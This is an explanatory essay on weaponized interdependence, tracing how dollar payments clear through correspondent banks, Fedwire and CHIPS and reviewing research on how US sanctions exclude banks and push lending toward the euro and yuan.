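# Weaponized interdependence and the dollar clearing chokepoint

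## How two foreign banks pay each other in dollars

In weaponized interdependence, a state uses its authority over a major hub in a shared international network to put pressure on others. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term in 2019, and the dollar payment system is its best-known example. Companies around the world price their trade in dollars, often when neither buyer nor seller is American, and most of the payments pass through accounts at a few large banks in the United States. Because those banks are subject to US law, the US government can monitor the payments, fine banks that handle forbidden ones and shut a foreign bank out of the system. Governments that wanted to enforce limits on AI development might try the same methods. Whether those methods would suit that purpose depends on how the payment system works, starting with the accounts that banks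 hold at one another.

### One payment, entry by entry

A bank in Azerbaijan whose customers trade in dollars needs somewhere to keep dollars. Opening an account at a bank already in the United States is simpler than opening a branch there. The bank that holds the account and makes payments on the other bank's behalf is called the correspondent, and the bank whose account it is is called the respondent. The account works much like a company's checking account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022), correspondents also clear checks, finance trade and settle currency deals for their respondents.

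The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, gives an example that is easy to follow through the books. A fertilizer producer in Belarus sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and invoices in dollars. The producer's bank has a dollar account at Citibank, and the customer's bank has one at JPMorgan Chase. If the invoice is for $1 million, these are the entries:

| Whose books | What changes |
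|---|---|
| Azerbaijani bank | Takes $1 million off the buyer's account |
| JPMorgan | Debits the Azerbaijani bank's dollar account by $1 million |
| Federal Reserve | Moves $1 million from JPMorgan's account to Citi's |
| Citi | Credits the Belarusian bank's dollar account with $1 million |
| Belarusian bank | Adds $1 million to the exporter's account |

The dollars that a foreign bank "has" are a debt that some other bank owes it. The payment has only changed who owes whom, and no money has crossed a border. JPMorgan owed $1 million to a bank in Azerbaijan before the payment, and now Citi owes $1 million to a bank in Belarus.

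Citi now owes the Belarusian bank $1 million and expects payment from JPMorgan in return. It could accept JPMorgan's promise to pay, but then it would carry the risk that JPMorgan failed before paying. Citi therefore wants a balance at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Such balances, called reserves, are a form of central bank money, which the Federal Reserve (2025) describes as free of credit and liquidity risk: the debtor cannot run out of dollars, and the holder can spend the balance at once. Only the Federal Reserve can issue reserves, and a bank needs an account there to hold them. So a sale of fertilizer between two former Soviet republics leads to an entry in the books of the US central bank. People in the trade say that the payment "goes through New York", where both JPMorgan and Citi have their headquarters.

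### Messaging, clearing and settlement

The Azerbaijani bank sends JPMorgan an order to pay, most likely over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT started in 1973 as a faster and more reliable replacement for telex. The Congressional Research Service put its traffic in 2022 at more than 46 million messages a day, and its users at over 11,000 financial and corporate entities in more than 200 countries. SWIFT is not a bank. It manages no accounts and holds no funds, so sending a message about $1 million does not itself move the money.

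Once the orders have arrived, clearing is the step of working out what the banks owe one another. For the fertilizer payment alone, JPMorgan owes Citi $1 million. But on an ordinary day, the large banks owe one another money on hundreds of thousands of orders, and offsetting these debts well greatly reduces the cash they need. Settlement is the final transfer that discharges the debt.

Two American systems handle large dollar payments after the messaging is done. The twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks run Fedwire, which settles payments one by one. The Clearing House, which Payments Dive (2026) describes as a bank-owned company, runs the Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS), which offsets payments against one another before settling them.

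Losing access to SWIFT affects a bank differently from losing its dollar account at an American bank, though news reports about sanctions often conflate the two. A bank cut off from SWIFT still owns the dollars in its account at Citi and could in principle order payments by a slower, less convenient route. If it loses the Citi account instead, it can still send payment messages, but no American bank will act on them.

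### Fedwire

A bank pays over Fedwire by instructing its Federal Reserve Bank to debit the paying bank's account and credit another participant's. This is called real-time gross settlement. It is "real-time" because the entry happens when the order goes through, and "gross" because nobody subtracts what the receiving bank may owe in return. Once the Federal Reserve Bank has processed the transfer, it is final and the sender cannot take it back. The maximum for a single transfer is one cent less than $10 billion.

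Transfers averaged $4.5 trillion a day in 2024, with about 210 million transfers over the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payment System and Reserve Bank Oversight*. A July 2025 press release from the Federal Reserve's payments arm, carried by Business Wire, put the daily average at more than $4.7 trillion. The average transfer in 2025 was $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*, but most transfers are far smaller. In 2024, the mean was $5.4 million and the median was only about $18,000. Most transfers are payments for customers, while most of the value is in payments that banks make to each other.

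Membership is broad within the United States. Depository institutions and certain other financial firms may take part if they have an account at a Federal Reserve Bank. The best available count is from 2008, when about 7,300 participants sent transfers, and the Federal Reserve (2024) still gave that figure in its description of the service. A foreign bank without such an account has to go through an institution that has one.

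Fedwire's opening hours affect trade abroad. Each business day, Monday to Friday, runs from 9 p.m. Eastern time the evening before until 7 p.m., so Fedwire is closed for most of the weekend. When the Federal Reserve asked for comments on longer hours, some respondents expected weekend demand from markets that work Sunday to Thursday, several of them in the Middle East. The Federal Reserve has since decided to open Fedwire six days a week, starting in 2028 or 2029.

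### CHIPS and the arithmetic of netting

Settling every payment in full is safe but expensive, because a bank must have the whole sum ready each time. CHIPS exists to reduce that cost by netting payments. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 100, B owes Bank C 90, and C owes A 95. The payments total 285.

| Bank | Pays out | Takes in | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| B | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| C | 95 | 90 | −5 |

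If A and C each pay in 5 and B takes out 10, every bank ends up with the same balance as if all three payments had been made in full, so 10 units of money settle 285 units of debt.

Without netting, the same three banks would need 285 between them to pay at the same moment. By taking turns, they could manage with 100. B pays C 90, C adds 5 of its own and pays A 95, and A adds 5 and pays B 100. This is still ten times as much as netting requires, and B must pay 90 before it has received anything. Each bank would rather wait for the others to go first. If they all wait, no payments go through, which bankers call gridlock.

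CHIPS nets payments continuously through the day rather than in one calculation at the close. Its software searches waiting payments for sets that offset one another, and settles a payment when the rules and available funding allow. In 2025 one dollar of funding settled about $26 of payments, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS* page. The three-bank example reaches 28.5 to one only because its debts form a circle. Netting can mean waiting for an offsetting payment, so participants may mark urgent payments for faster settlement and give up some of the saving. The Clearing House says that 95 percent of payments settle in seconds, subject to funding and the priorities banks set. Once settled, a CHIPS payment is as irrevocable as one on Fedwire.

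CHIPS is moving more money with fewer participants. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) put the daily average at $2.01 trillion in 2025 and $2.21 trillion in 2026 up to April, when the system was handling about 660,000 payments a day, averaging about $3.4 million each. In 2011 the daily average was $1.61 trillion. Over the same years the number of participants fell from 52 to 42. The company's page on the system now lists 43 direct participants, probably because Huntington Bank recently joined, as FF News reported.

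Some of these participants are foreign. The South China Morning Post's *How the US uses the dollar payments system to impose sanctions*, an explainer from about 2020, named the Chinese state-owned banks Bank of China and Bank of Communications among the members, and said that members must comply with US sanctions to keep their place. Thousands of other banks can use CHIPS only through a correspondent bank that is a member.

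JPMorgan and Citi could settle the fertilizer payment over either system. The two systems' daily totals add up to nearly $7 trillion, but that sum does not measure the world's dollar trade. Both systems also carry domestic business, including financial market deals unrelated to exports, and the published totals do not separate out payments between foreigners.

### Payments that stay off the American systems

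Some dollar payments don't go through Fedwire or CHIPS, such as transfers between two customers of the same bank. If the Azerbaijani and Belarusian banks both kept accounts at Citi, Citi would debit one and credit the other, completing the payment without any entry at the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service overview describes the same arrangement, in which Bank A pays Bank C across the books of Bank B, where both hold accounts. A payment through Citi still passes through the United States because Citi is an American bank.

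The same thing can happen entirely abroad. When two traders with dollar accounts at the same bank in Dubai pay each other, the bank moves the money between their accounts on its own books. The total it owes in dollars stays the same, so it needs no dollars from anyone else. But when one of the traders pays somebody who banks elsewhere, the Dubai bank has to deliver dollars that the other bank will accept, and for that it needs a correspondent.

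Banks can also pass a dollar payment along a chain of correspondents outside the United States. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, every extra bank in the chain adds administration and another round of compliance checks, and ties up money deposited in advance. Because these banks do not settle through the Federal Reserve, each depends on the next one staying solvent, and the payment lacks the finality of a Fedwire transfer.

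China has gone further and built dollar clearing at home. In 2008 it launched a domestic system through which Chinese banks can settle dollar payments with the central bank, and in 2009 it expanded the system to connect mainland banks with Hong Kong's own dollar clearing system. The South China Morning Post explained that the banks settle first with the domestic authorities, who then clear the payments in the United States in one consolidated transaction. The American bank handling that transaction sees a lump sum and has much less information about the individual payments in it. Guan Tao, chief economist at the investment banking arm of Bank of China, thought this could help Chinese banks get around American sanctions. But the lump sum still has to clear in the United States, and Guan conceded that the banks might not escape US jurisdiction.

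The remaining option is to stop using dollars. The Belarusian exporter could invoice in yuan or rubles and have a correspondent outside the United States clear the payment, if the buyer agrees and both sides have some use for the currency.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions ban dealings that involve US persons, US territory or, as the US government reads the law, US banks. They bind JPMorgan and Citi directly, so neither may move money for a blocked person or company without permission, even if both parties to the deal are abroad.

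Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreigners for dealings that have no link to the United States. Bank of Kunlun, a regional Chinese lender, lost access to the international payment system in 2012 because it had financed deals with Iran.

The fertilizer sale shows how far each kind of sanction reaches. If the US Treasury designated the Belarusian bank, formally listing it as a sanctions target, Citi would probably end the relationship, and the Belarusian bank would have to look for dollars further down a chain of foreign intermediaries. A Dubai bank could keep handling its payments in dirhams without violating primary sanctions, as long as no American bank or person was involved. To stop those payments, Washington would have to threaten to cut off the Dubai bank's own account in New York.

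## The theory of power through network hubs

A threat to the Dubai bank's account in New York is effective only if the bank cannot get dollars elsewhere on similar terms. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) aims to explain why so many banks and companies come to rely on the same few intermediaries, and when a government can use that reliance to gain power over people outside its borders.

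### How hubs form

A network consists of nodes and the ties between them. In the payment network, a node is a bank, and a tie can be an account that one bank holds at another. A node's degree is the number of ties it has, and a hub is a node with a far higher degree than most.

Banks would want a hub because it reduces the number of accounts they need. Suppose 100 banks all need to pay one another. If every pair sets up its own account, they need 4,950 accounts (100 × 99 ÷ 2), each with some money in it. If 99 of the banks instead open an account at the hundredth, they need only 99 accounts, and any two of them can pay each other through that one intermediary. The hundredth bank now has a degree of 99, while each of the others has a degree of 1. It also handles every payment between them, although they only wanted to save money.

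Farrell and Newman borrow several explanations of why networks grow unequal. One is preferential attachment, in which a newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. In the simplest version, the probability is proportional to existing ties, so a bank that holds accounts for 60 others is three times as likely to win the next customer as a bank that holds 20. Even an accidental early lead tends to become a wide gap. Statisticians disagree about which curve best fits the result, but the political argument depends only on a few nodes having very many ties and most having few.

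Network effects give newcomers a motive for preferential attachment, because some services become more valuable to each user as more people use them. SWIFT grew this way. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system for payment messages and hoped that other banks would pay to use it. Its rivals in Europe and the United States did not want to depend on a competitor, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative and put it near Brussels to stay out of the contest between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, a small fraction of its later membership, and it became a far bigger hub than First National City's system.

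Competition law then enlarged SWIFT's network further. SWIFT had refused to admit the French postal service, which ran a banking business, because SWIFT said it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly, and SWIFT had to loosen its membership rules. As more institutions joined, the network became harder to do without.

Farrell and Newman also mention that outsiders connect to central nodes to learn from them, since those nodes are exposed to more deals and have more relationships than others. The idea comes from research on innovation and company alliances, and it probably explains less about payments, since a bank opens a dollar account mainly because its customers need dollars.

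### Why users stay

A bank that leaves SWIFT for a better network gains little if the banks it deals with still use SWIFT. Anyone who wants to replace a hub must therefore offer a better service and persuade many users to move at about the same time. Facebook kept its users for the same reason, even though some rivals intruded less on their privacy. Economists call this lock-in. Farrell and Newman expect it to hold over the short to medium term, and only as long as users are better off staying than leaving. A government that keeps using a hub against others makes staying less attractive.

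Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggests that foreign banks and governments allowed themselves to become so dependent because they had little reason to worry. The United States was at the center of world capital markets long before it made much use of financial sanctions. Some Treasury officials resisted the first tentative sanctions as counterproductive and were later surprised by how well they worked. Companies and nonprofits, many of them based outside the United States, had built much of the infrastructure, and they aroused less suspicion than a state-owned company like Gazprom, the Russian gas exporter. Drezner thinks this may be why governments have had less success in using energy and transport networks as weapons, since potential customers could see that a state was behind them and were wary of joining.

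### The expectation that hubs would fade

Many scholars had expected globalization to spread power out. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the best-known version of this view in the 1970s, describing an ideal type they called complex interdependence. In such a world, many channels connect societies, and governments are only some of the actors using them. No issue ranks permanently above the others, and force is irrelevant between the countries concerned. Keohane and Nye thought international monetary relations already came close to this in some respects.

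Keohane and Nye's *Globalization* (2000) argued that cheap communication was bringing more of the world closer to the ideal of complex interdependence. The number of international nongovernmental organizations had more than quadrupled in the 1990s, to over 26,000. Keohane and Nye still expected power to matter, with politics reflecting who depended more on whom. They also rejected the fashionable claim that technology had "democratized" finance, because influence in markets depends on money and people start with unequal amounts of it.

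In *US is not the world's hub*, a March 2002 article in The Christian Science Monitor, Nye wrote that the United States was central to many networks but was not a hub with dependent countries as its spokes. Europe and Japan were alternative centers for trade, and London, Frankfurt and Tokyo also moved capital to emerging markets. Americans were vulnerable too, as the financial crises of 1997 had shown. Drawing on network theory, Nye argued that a central player gains most from "structural holes", gaps where the other participants have no connection to one another, and that the internet was filling those gaps cheaply. Projections suggested that by 2003 there would be 60 million more internet users abroad than in the United States, and that American dominance of the internet would decline.

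Farrell and Newman reply that the main economic networks moved the other way, toward a hub-and-spoke shape. Counting users abroad was a poor guide to this because a new user in Brazil or India who connects through an American company adds a tie to the American hub. They cite a 2016 estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic ran through Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia. Similarly, London and Tokyo are large financial centers, but a bank in either city usually needs an American correspondent to send dollars to another bank.

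### Watching and excluding

Farrell and Newman identify two ways a state with authority over a hub can gain from it. Through the panopticon effect, its officials can collect information about other people's dealings as they pass through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone. Through the chokepoint effect, the state can put pressure on others by shutting them out of the hub or threatening to.

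Political scientists already had two explanations of economic power. One was market size, since a country with many rich consumers can set conditions for selling to them. The other was bilateral dependence, in which one country needs something from another and has no ready substitute. Neither does much to explain American power over the sale of Belarusian fertilizer to Azerbaijan. The United States could close its own market to the fertilizer without affecting the sale, and neither country needs American goods to complete it. The United States can reach the seller and the buyer's banks because they settle in dollars.

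Drezner points out that a country can change its dependence on a single partner more easily than its dependence on a whole network. An importer that quarrels with one supplier can look for another, but a bank that loses access to a payment hub has to replace its connections to everyone it reached through that hub. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and Europe had been able to close only their own markets, their adversaries could readily have found other financial partners.

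Some markets have no hub to exploit. Oil has many sellers and buyers, and traders can redirect cargoes, so Farrell and Newman see no single point from which a state could control the market. They also expect a country with little foreign business to be less exposed, because less of its activity passes through anyone else's network.

### Jurisdiction and institutions

A state can use a hub only if it has jurisdiction over it, either because the equipment is on its territory or because the operator is subject to its law. Farrell and Newman think only the United States, the European Union, increasingly China, and perhaps a couple of others meet this condition. Where several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together.

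The state also needs domestic institutions that can use the hub. It must have laws that let officials demand data from the operator or order it to refuse customers, an agency to issue the orders, and enough domestic political support to keep using these powers. A state may have the institutions for surveillance but not those for exclusion, or the reverse. European privacy law, for example, limits what data internet companies may collect and keep, so European governments have less data to examine. These institutions change slowly. They usually come out of hard political fights, and citizens may fear that a government will use new powers against them as well as foreigners.

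### Britain before 1914

Britain once held a comparable position. According to Connolly's *The Fourth Fighting Service* (2024), British companies controlled up to 70 percent of the world's telegraph cables, and more than half of seaborne trade sailed under the British flag with finance from London. *Saving the City*, in the London Review of Books, adds that payments for much of the world's trade went through financial institutions in the City, London's financial district. Connolly compares sterling and the telegraph to today's dollar and SWIFT, except that a single state, Britain, had both sterling and the telegraph.

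In *Planning Armageddon*, the historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the British Admiralty planned to use Britain's near-monopolies in banking, communications and shipping as a weapon to bring about a rapid collapse in Germany. Farrell and Newman cite the plan as a precedent for the chokepoint effect. Critics of Lambert's account deny that the evidence shows such a confident strategy. Connolly relies heavily on the account for these years.

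The government was divided over the plan. In 1911 Prime Minister Asquith appointed a committee under Lord Desart, an expert in maritime law, to study wartime trade with the enemy. The Admiralty told the committee that economic pressure could force Germany to sue for peace. The senior official at the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, replied that intervention on this scale would probably backfire on Britain. Bankers who advised the committee warned that some of the City's acceptance houses, firms that guaranteed payment on trade bills, could collapse if German customers stopped paying their debts. One banker advised interfering with international finance as little as possible.

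The Treasury's senior official refused to sign the report for four months, and the committee deleted large parts of its material on banking and finance. The final 475-page version reached Asquith in December 1912. He and the Cabinet accepted its recommendation to stop all trade with Germany at the outbreak of war and leave the City alone. In the summer of 1914, a financial panic closed every major stock exchange before Britain entered the war. The government soon abandoned economic warfare on the planned scale and relied on a blockade instead. *Economic planning before 1914*, an article by the historian Martin Horn in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, attributes the retreat to pressure from the City and fear of how neutral countries, above all the United States, would react.

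Britain had jurisdiction over the hub but lacked institutions willing and able to use it. But the bankers and the Treasury had a serious argument against using it. Germany owed London money, so an attack through the City would also have hurt the City, and a better-organized government would have faced the same problem.

Even watching trade was harder than Britain's position might suggest. Farrell and Newman quote the historian Harold James, who wrote that Britain's place at the center of trade, finance and insurance gave its planners a unique insight into the movement of strategic goods. But Connolly reports that in the first years of the century, the director of naval intelligence told the prime minister that no responsible authority had ever produced anything close to accurate trade figures. The navy had to send a Captain Inglefield and a small staff around London to look for data, because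 no government office was collecting the information that passed through the City every day.

### The test in finance and on the internet

Farrell and Newman tried out their argument on two modern networks, financial messaging and the internet. They chose these partly because people often described both as decentralized, and partly because the United States had different authority over each. They called this a plausibility probe, a check on whether a theory fits well enough to deserve further work.

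| | Financial messaging (SWIFT) | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the hub | Shared by the United States and the EU | United States |
| Institutions able to demand data | Yes | Yes |
| Institutions able to order exclusion | Yes, if both sides agree | No |
| Expected effects | Panopticon and chokepoint | Panopticon only |

In finance, the United States and Europe achieved both effects. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data by subpoena after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and in 2012 EU rules, adopted partly under American pressure, forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

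The US government conducted internet surveillance on an enormous scale. The National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence service, obtained data from technology companies and tapped the cables and exchanges through which foreign traffic entered the country. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former NSA director. But the government had promised in the 1990s to let internet businesses largely regulate themselves, and its power to make technology companies cut others off did not compare with its power over banks. It even wrote exceptions into its Iran sanctions so that technology companies could support open communication there.

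The internet result fits the prediction, but it has a second explanation. Presidents from Clinton to Obama believed that an open internet helped American companies and spread democracy, so they had little desire to exclude anyone. Farrell and Newman give both reasons, but one cannot tell from this case how much each mattered, because Congress might have created the missing powers if a president had pressed for them.

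Europe's record provides better evidence that institutions matter. SWIFT was subject to EU law, and European governments had their own worries about Iran's nuclear program. Yet the EU's financial regulation was fragmented, and the EU could use SWIFT to exclude others only when its members agreed unanimously and the United States was pushing them. In data privacy, where the EU has strong institutions and influence over important hubs, it has been able to impose its rules on others.

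The expectation that allies who share jurisdiction over a hub must agree to its use has held up less well. In 2018, the United States threatened to act against SWIFT, and SWIFT cut off major Iranian banks despite European objections. Europe evidently had less of a veto than the theory implied.

Dollar clearing was not one of the two cases. Farrell and Newman list Citibank and CHIPS among the important intermediaries of world finance, but their only support for the view that clearing works in a similar way is anecdotal evidence and a reference to their own unpublished research. Their conditions suggest that American power should be greater over clearing than over SWIFT. Fedwire, CHIPS and the large correspondent banks all operate under US law, and the Treasury, through its office OFAC, can already order them to block payments, so Washington should need no ally's consent.

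Another difference is that SWIFT is one organization, while CHIPS has dozens of member banks that compete for foreign customers. Competition may lower a foreign bank's fees, but the bank can't avoid a US ban by switching from Citi to JPMorgan, because both must obey the US government.

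## How concentrated the dollar network is, and what exclusion does to a bank

A few correspondent banks connect most of the dollar network, even though more than 40 banks take part in CHIPS and thousands of institutions use Fedwire. Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, measured how much the network depends on these correspondents and tracked what happened to banks sanctioned between 2021 and 2025.

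### Ten banks at the center

Matvos and Neiman used data that financial institutions license. The records show which banks act as correspondents for which others, in what currency and country, and how these relationships change over time. Of the banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90 percent have one for dollars, 88 percent for euros, 62 percent for pounds and 34 percent for yuan, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's account of the study. Chains of dollar or euro correspondents connect four to five times as many cross-border pairs of banks as yuan chains do. They average about three hops between banks, as in the fertilizer payment, compared with nearly four for yuan chains.

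The euro is almost the dollar's equal by these counts, but the dollar network depends far more on its largest hubs. The ten banks with the highest PageRank, a measure of how central each bank is to the network, account for 77 percent of the total in the dollar network, compared with 51 percent in the euro network and 52 percent in the yuan network.

PageRank models a walker who starts at a random bank, follows one of its correspondent accounts to another bank, and keeps going. A bank's score is roughly the share of time the walker spends there, so the scores add up to 100 percent. In the earlier example, 99 banks each keep one account at a hundredth. If the walker can follow accounts in either direction, every second step leads back to the hub, so the hub scores about 50 percent and each of the others about half a percent. A tie to a busy bank counts for more than one to an obscure bank,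 because the walker passes through the busy bank more often.

PageRank, however, counts relationships, not the money that passes through them. A correspondent with hundreds of small customers can score higher than one that moves far larger sums for a few big ones. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, that active correspondent relationships fell by about 20 percent worldwide between 2012 and 2019. The total volume of payment messages did not fall, so the remaining relationships must have carried more messages on average.

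### Banks under sanctions

The worldwide decline in correspondent relationships also makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable, since a bank that lost a correspondent after being sanctioned might have lost it anyway. Matvos and Neiman therefore compared sanctioned and unsanctioned banks in the same country, which was possible because governments rarely sanction every bank, even in a country like Russia.

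Among banks that reported at least one correspondent in any currency, the Becker Friedman Institute gives these shares:

| Correspondent for | Before designation | After designation |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 87% | 28% |
| Euros | 85% | 22% |
| Pounds | 53% | 9% |

A bank that lost every correspondent drops out of the percentages, so the fall among all sanctioned banks may have been steeper.

Banks that the United States designated lost dollar clearing at European and Asian banks as well as American ones. They also lost correspondents for yuan and, to a lesser extent, rubles. These losses are harder to explain by US jurisdiction, because a yuan payment need not go through an American bank. Fear of American penalties probably explains part of them. Ma reports in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* that the threat of US sanctions slows payments between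 China and Russia, even though the two countries now settle most of their trade in their own currencies.

More than a quarter of the sanctioned banks in the table still had a dollar correspondent, but usually a less central one. The combined PageRank score of a bank's dollar correspondents typically fell from about 12 percent before designation to about 3 percent afterwards, mainly because the large American banks had ended the relationship. The ten biggest hubs average 7.7 percent each, so the typical bank went from the equivalent of one and a half such hubs to less than half of one. Among the banks that kept dollar access, the number of hops needed to reach banks in their countries' top five trading partners typically rose by about a third, for example from three to four.

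The correspondent data don't show how much money still gets through these longer chains. A listed account may be idle, and a bank with one remaining correspondent might send nearly all its old payments through that correspondent or have most of them refused. Matvos and Neiman think payments probably became slower, costlier and riskier, but they infer this from the shape of the network, without records of fees or delays.

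About $9 billion of Iranian funds passed through accounts in the United States in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* summarizes. Iranian entities reached the accounts through foreign companies and banks that had American correspondents. The year's total was less than 0.2 percent of what Fedwire and CHIPS together handle in a single day, which suggests how hard these funds are to pick out. The total doesn't measure how well the sanctions work, because nobody knows how much Iran would have sent without them.

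Banks may also adjust before they are sanctioned. In *Crime and Punishment*, Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena studied Russian banks between 2014 and 2019, when Western governments imposed sanctions in stages and banks could guess who might be next. The banks that were later sanctioned cut their foreign assets early, compared with similar banks. At first they increased their foreign liabilities, because depositors at home were withdrawing money. If banks behaved the same way after 2021, the "before" column would already include some of the adjustment.

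### Unsanctioned neighbors and the turn to the yuan

When a government sanctions several banks in one country, their customers can move to banks that are still free to trade in dollars. If those banks expanded to meet the demand, even broad sanctions might have little effect on the country as a whole.

Matvos and Neiman found the opposite in the four countries where sanctions grew most sharply: Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia. Unsanctioned banks there lost connections in dollars, euros and pounds, especially their direct correspondents in the countries that issue those currencies. They think the likely reason is de-risking, in which a bank drops lawful customers because serving them might lead to penalties or expensive checks. That is plausible, but the effect of de-risking is hard to separate from that of lost trade. An exporter that can no longer sell to Europe receives fewer euro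 payments, so its bank has less reason to keep a euro account.

If sanctions also harm unsanctioned banks, the gap between them and sanctioned banks understates how much designation and its side effects harm a bank.

The unsanctioned banks turned to other currencies, above all the yuan. In 2021, dollar or euro correspondents provided the shortest route from a bank in Belarus to more than 80 percent of financial institutions abroad, and yuan correspondents almost never did. By 2025, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, the dollar and euro together provided the shortest route to fewer than half. The yuan provided it to about 20 percent, more than the dollar alone. The shift toward the yuan remains after Matvos and Neiman account for changes in trade with China, so trade doesn't fully explain it. These figures measure which routes were available and don't show how much the Belarusian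 banks used them.

Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025, and the shares of the dollar and euro barely moved. Banks seem to have built other connections mainly in countries already under sanctions, and there is little sign so far that banks elsewhere have done so as a precaution.

### Lending to Russia after 2014

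Russia was under narrower financial sanctions for years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After it invaded Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted new credit to selected large Russian companies, mostly in energy and finance. Most Russian companies could still borrow from Western banks, and the rules were the same for every currency.

Yet foreign banks lending to Russia moved out of dollars. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) found that the dollar's share of their claims on Russia fell from about 65 percent in 2014 to 25 percent in 2021, while the euro's share rose from 20 to 45 percent. Total lending shrank, which by itself could change the shares, but lending in euros also grew in absolute terms.

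Their explanation rests on how dollar payments clear. A bank that lends dollars to a Russian company needs correspondent banks to pass on the repayments. Under US rules, a correspondent can be liable for a forbidden payment even if it did not know the payment was forbidden, so it may refuse any payment it can't check to its satisfaction. If it refuses, a borrower who is willing and able to repay cannot get the money to the lender. The same loan in euros carries less of this risk.

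Garofalo and colleagues examined company balance sheets and found that the growth in euro debt came entirely from companies that were not under sanctions. This counts against the simpler explanation that sanctioned companies used euros to evade the rules.

They then used confidential data on every bank resident in the United Kingdom, including the branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks, to separate a bank's nationality from the currency it lent in. Banks whose parent company was in a sanctioning country cut their claims on Russia by about half relative to other banks. But in both groups, euro claims on Russia grew by a factor of between 3.5 and 7.5 relative to dollar claims, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Banks from countries that had imposed no sanctions evidently shared the worry about getting dollars through New York. Banks with Russian business also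 lent more in euros, relative to dollars, in other countries that were less aligned with the West.

Loan prices support the same conclusion. On syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, the same Russian borrower paid about 0.55 percentage points more to borrow in dollars than on comparable terms in euros. Garofalo and colleagues estimate that the relative price of euro loans fell 19 percent while their relative volume rose about 95 percent. From these changes they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 3 to 5, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the relative price of euro loans goes with a 3 to 5 percent rise in their relative quantity. Borrowers and lenders could therefore substitute one currency for the other fairly easily.

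The switch reduced the share of foreign banks' claims on Russia that Washington and its allies could control. Garofalo and colleagues count a claim as controlled by the American coalition if it is in dollars or held by an American or allied bank. By that measure, the coalition controlled close to 100 percent of these claims before 2014, mostly because non-American banks lent in dollars, and about 74 percent at the end of 2021. The share would have fallen further if allied banks had not kept lending in other currencies. Sanctions can still reach a euro loan from a French bank, but the European Union now has to agree to them.

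### Why a small alternative matters

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger argue that a government with close to complete control of a market loses power much faster than it loses control. By their argument, a government whose control falls to 74 percent loses much more than a quarter of its power.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, Econometrica, 2026) starts from the idea that a target compares the cost of obeying with the cost of being cut off. Suppose a Dubai bank earns $50 million a year from business that needs a dollar account, and $10 million from a customer that Washington wants it to drop. The bank will drop the customer, because obeying costs $10 million and refusing costs $50 million. If another clearing route would preserve $45 million of the dollar business, refusing costs only $5 million, and the bank keeps the customer.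 A government can raise the cost of refusal by combining threats, such as cutting off both dollars and semiconductors, and in the model it never does worse by combining every threat it can.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for part of this cost. Let *s* be the share of a country's spending on foreign suppliers of a service that goes to suppliers under one state's control, and let *e* be the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, which they assume is greater than 1. In the standard model they use, the cost *P* of a unit of the service, raised to the power 1 − *e*, is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Exclusion removes the fraction *s* of the sum and leaves 1 − *s*. Converting the sum back into a cost gives the factor by which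 exclusion multiplies it:

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1))

With *e* = 2, the exponent is −1, so the factor is 1/(1 − *s*). Exclusion makes the service ten times as expensive if the state controls 90 percent and five times as expensive if it controls 80 percent.

| Share controlled | *e* = 1.78 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 85% | 11.4 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
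| 90% | 19.1 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 46.6 | 20.0 | 2.7 |

Clayton and colleagues use a value of 1.78 for finance, which combines earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. They acknowledge that such estimates are noisy. The last column uses the middle of the range that Garofalo and colleagues found for Russian loans, which makes exclusion look far less harmful. But that range describes a switch from dollars to euros. Replacing all American and European finance with Chinese finance would presumably be much harder, which is a reason to use a lower number.

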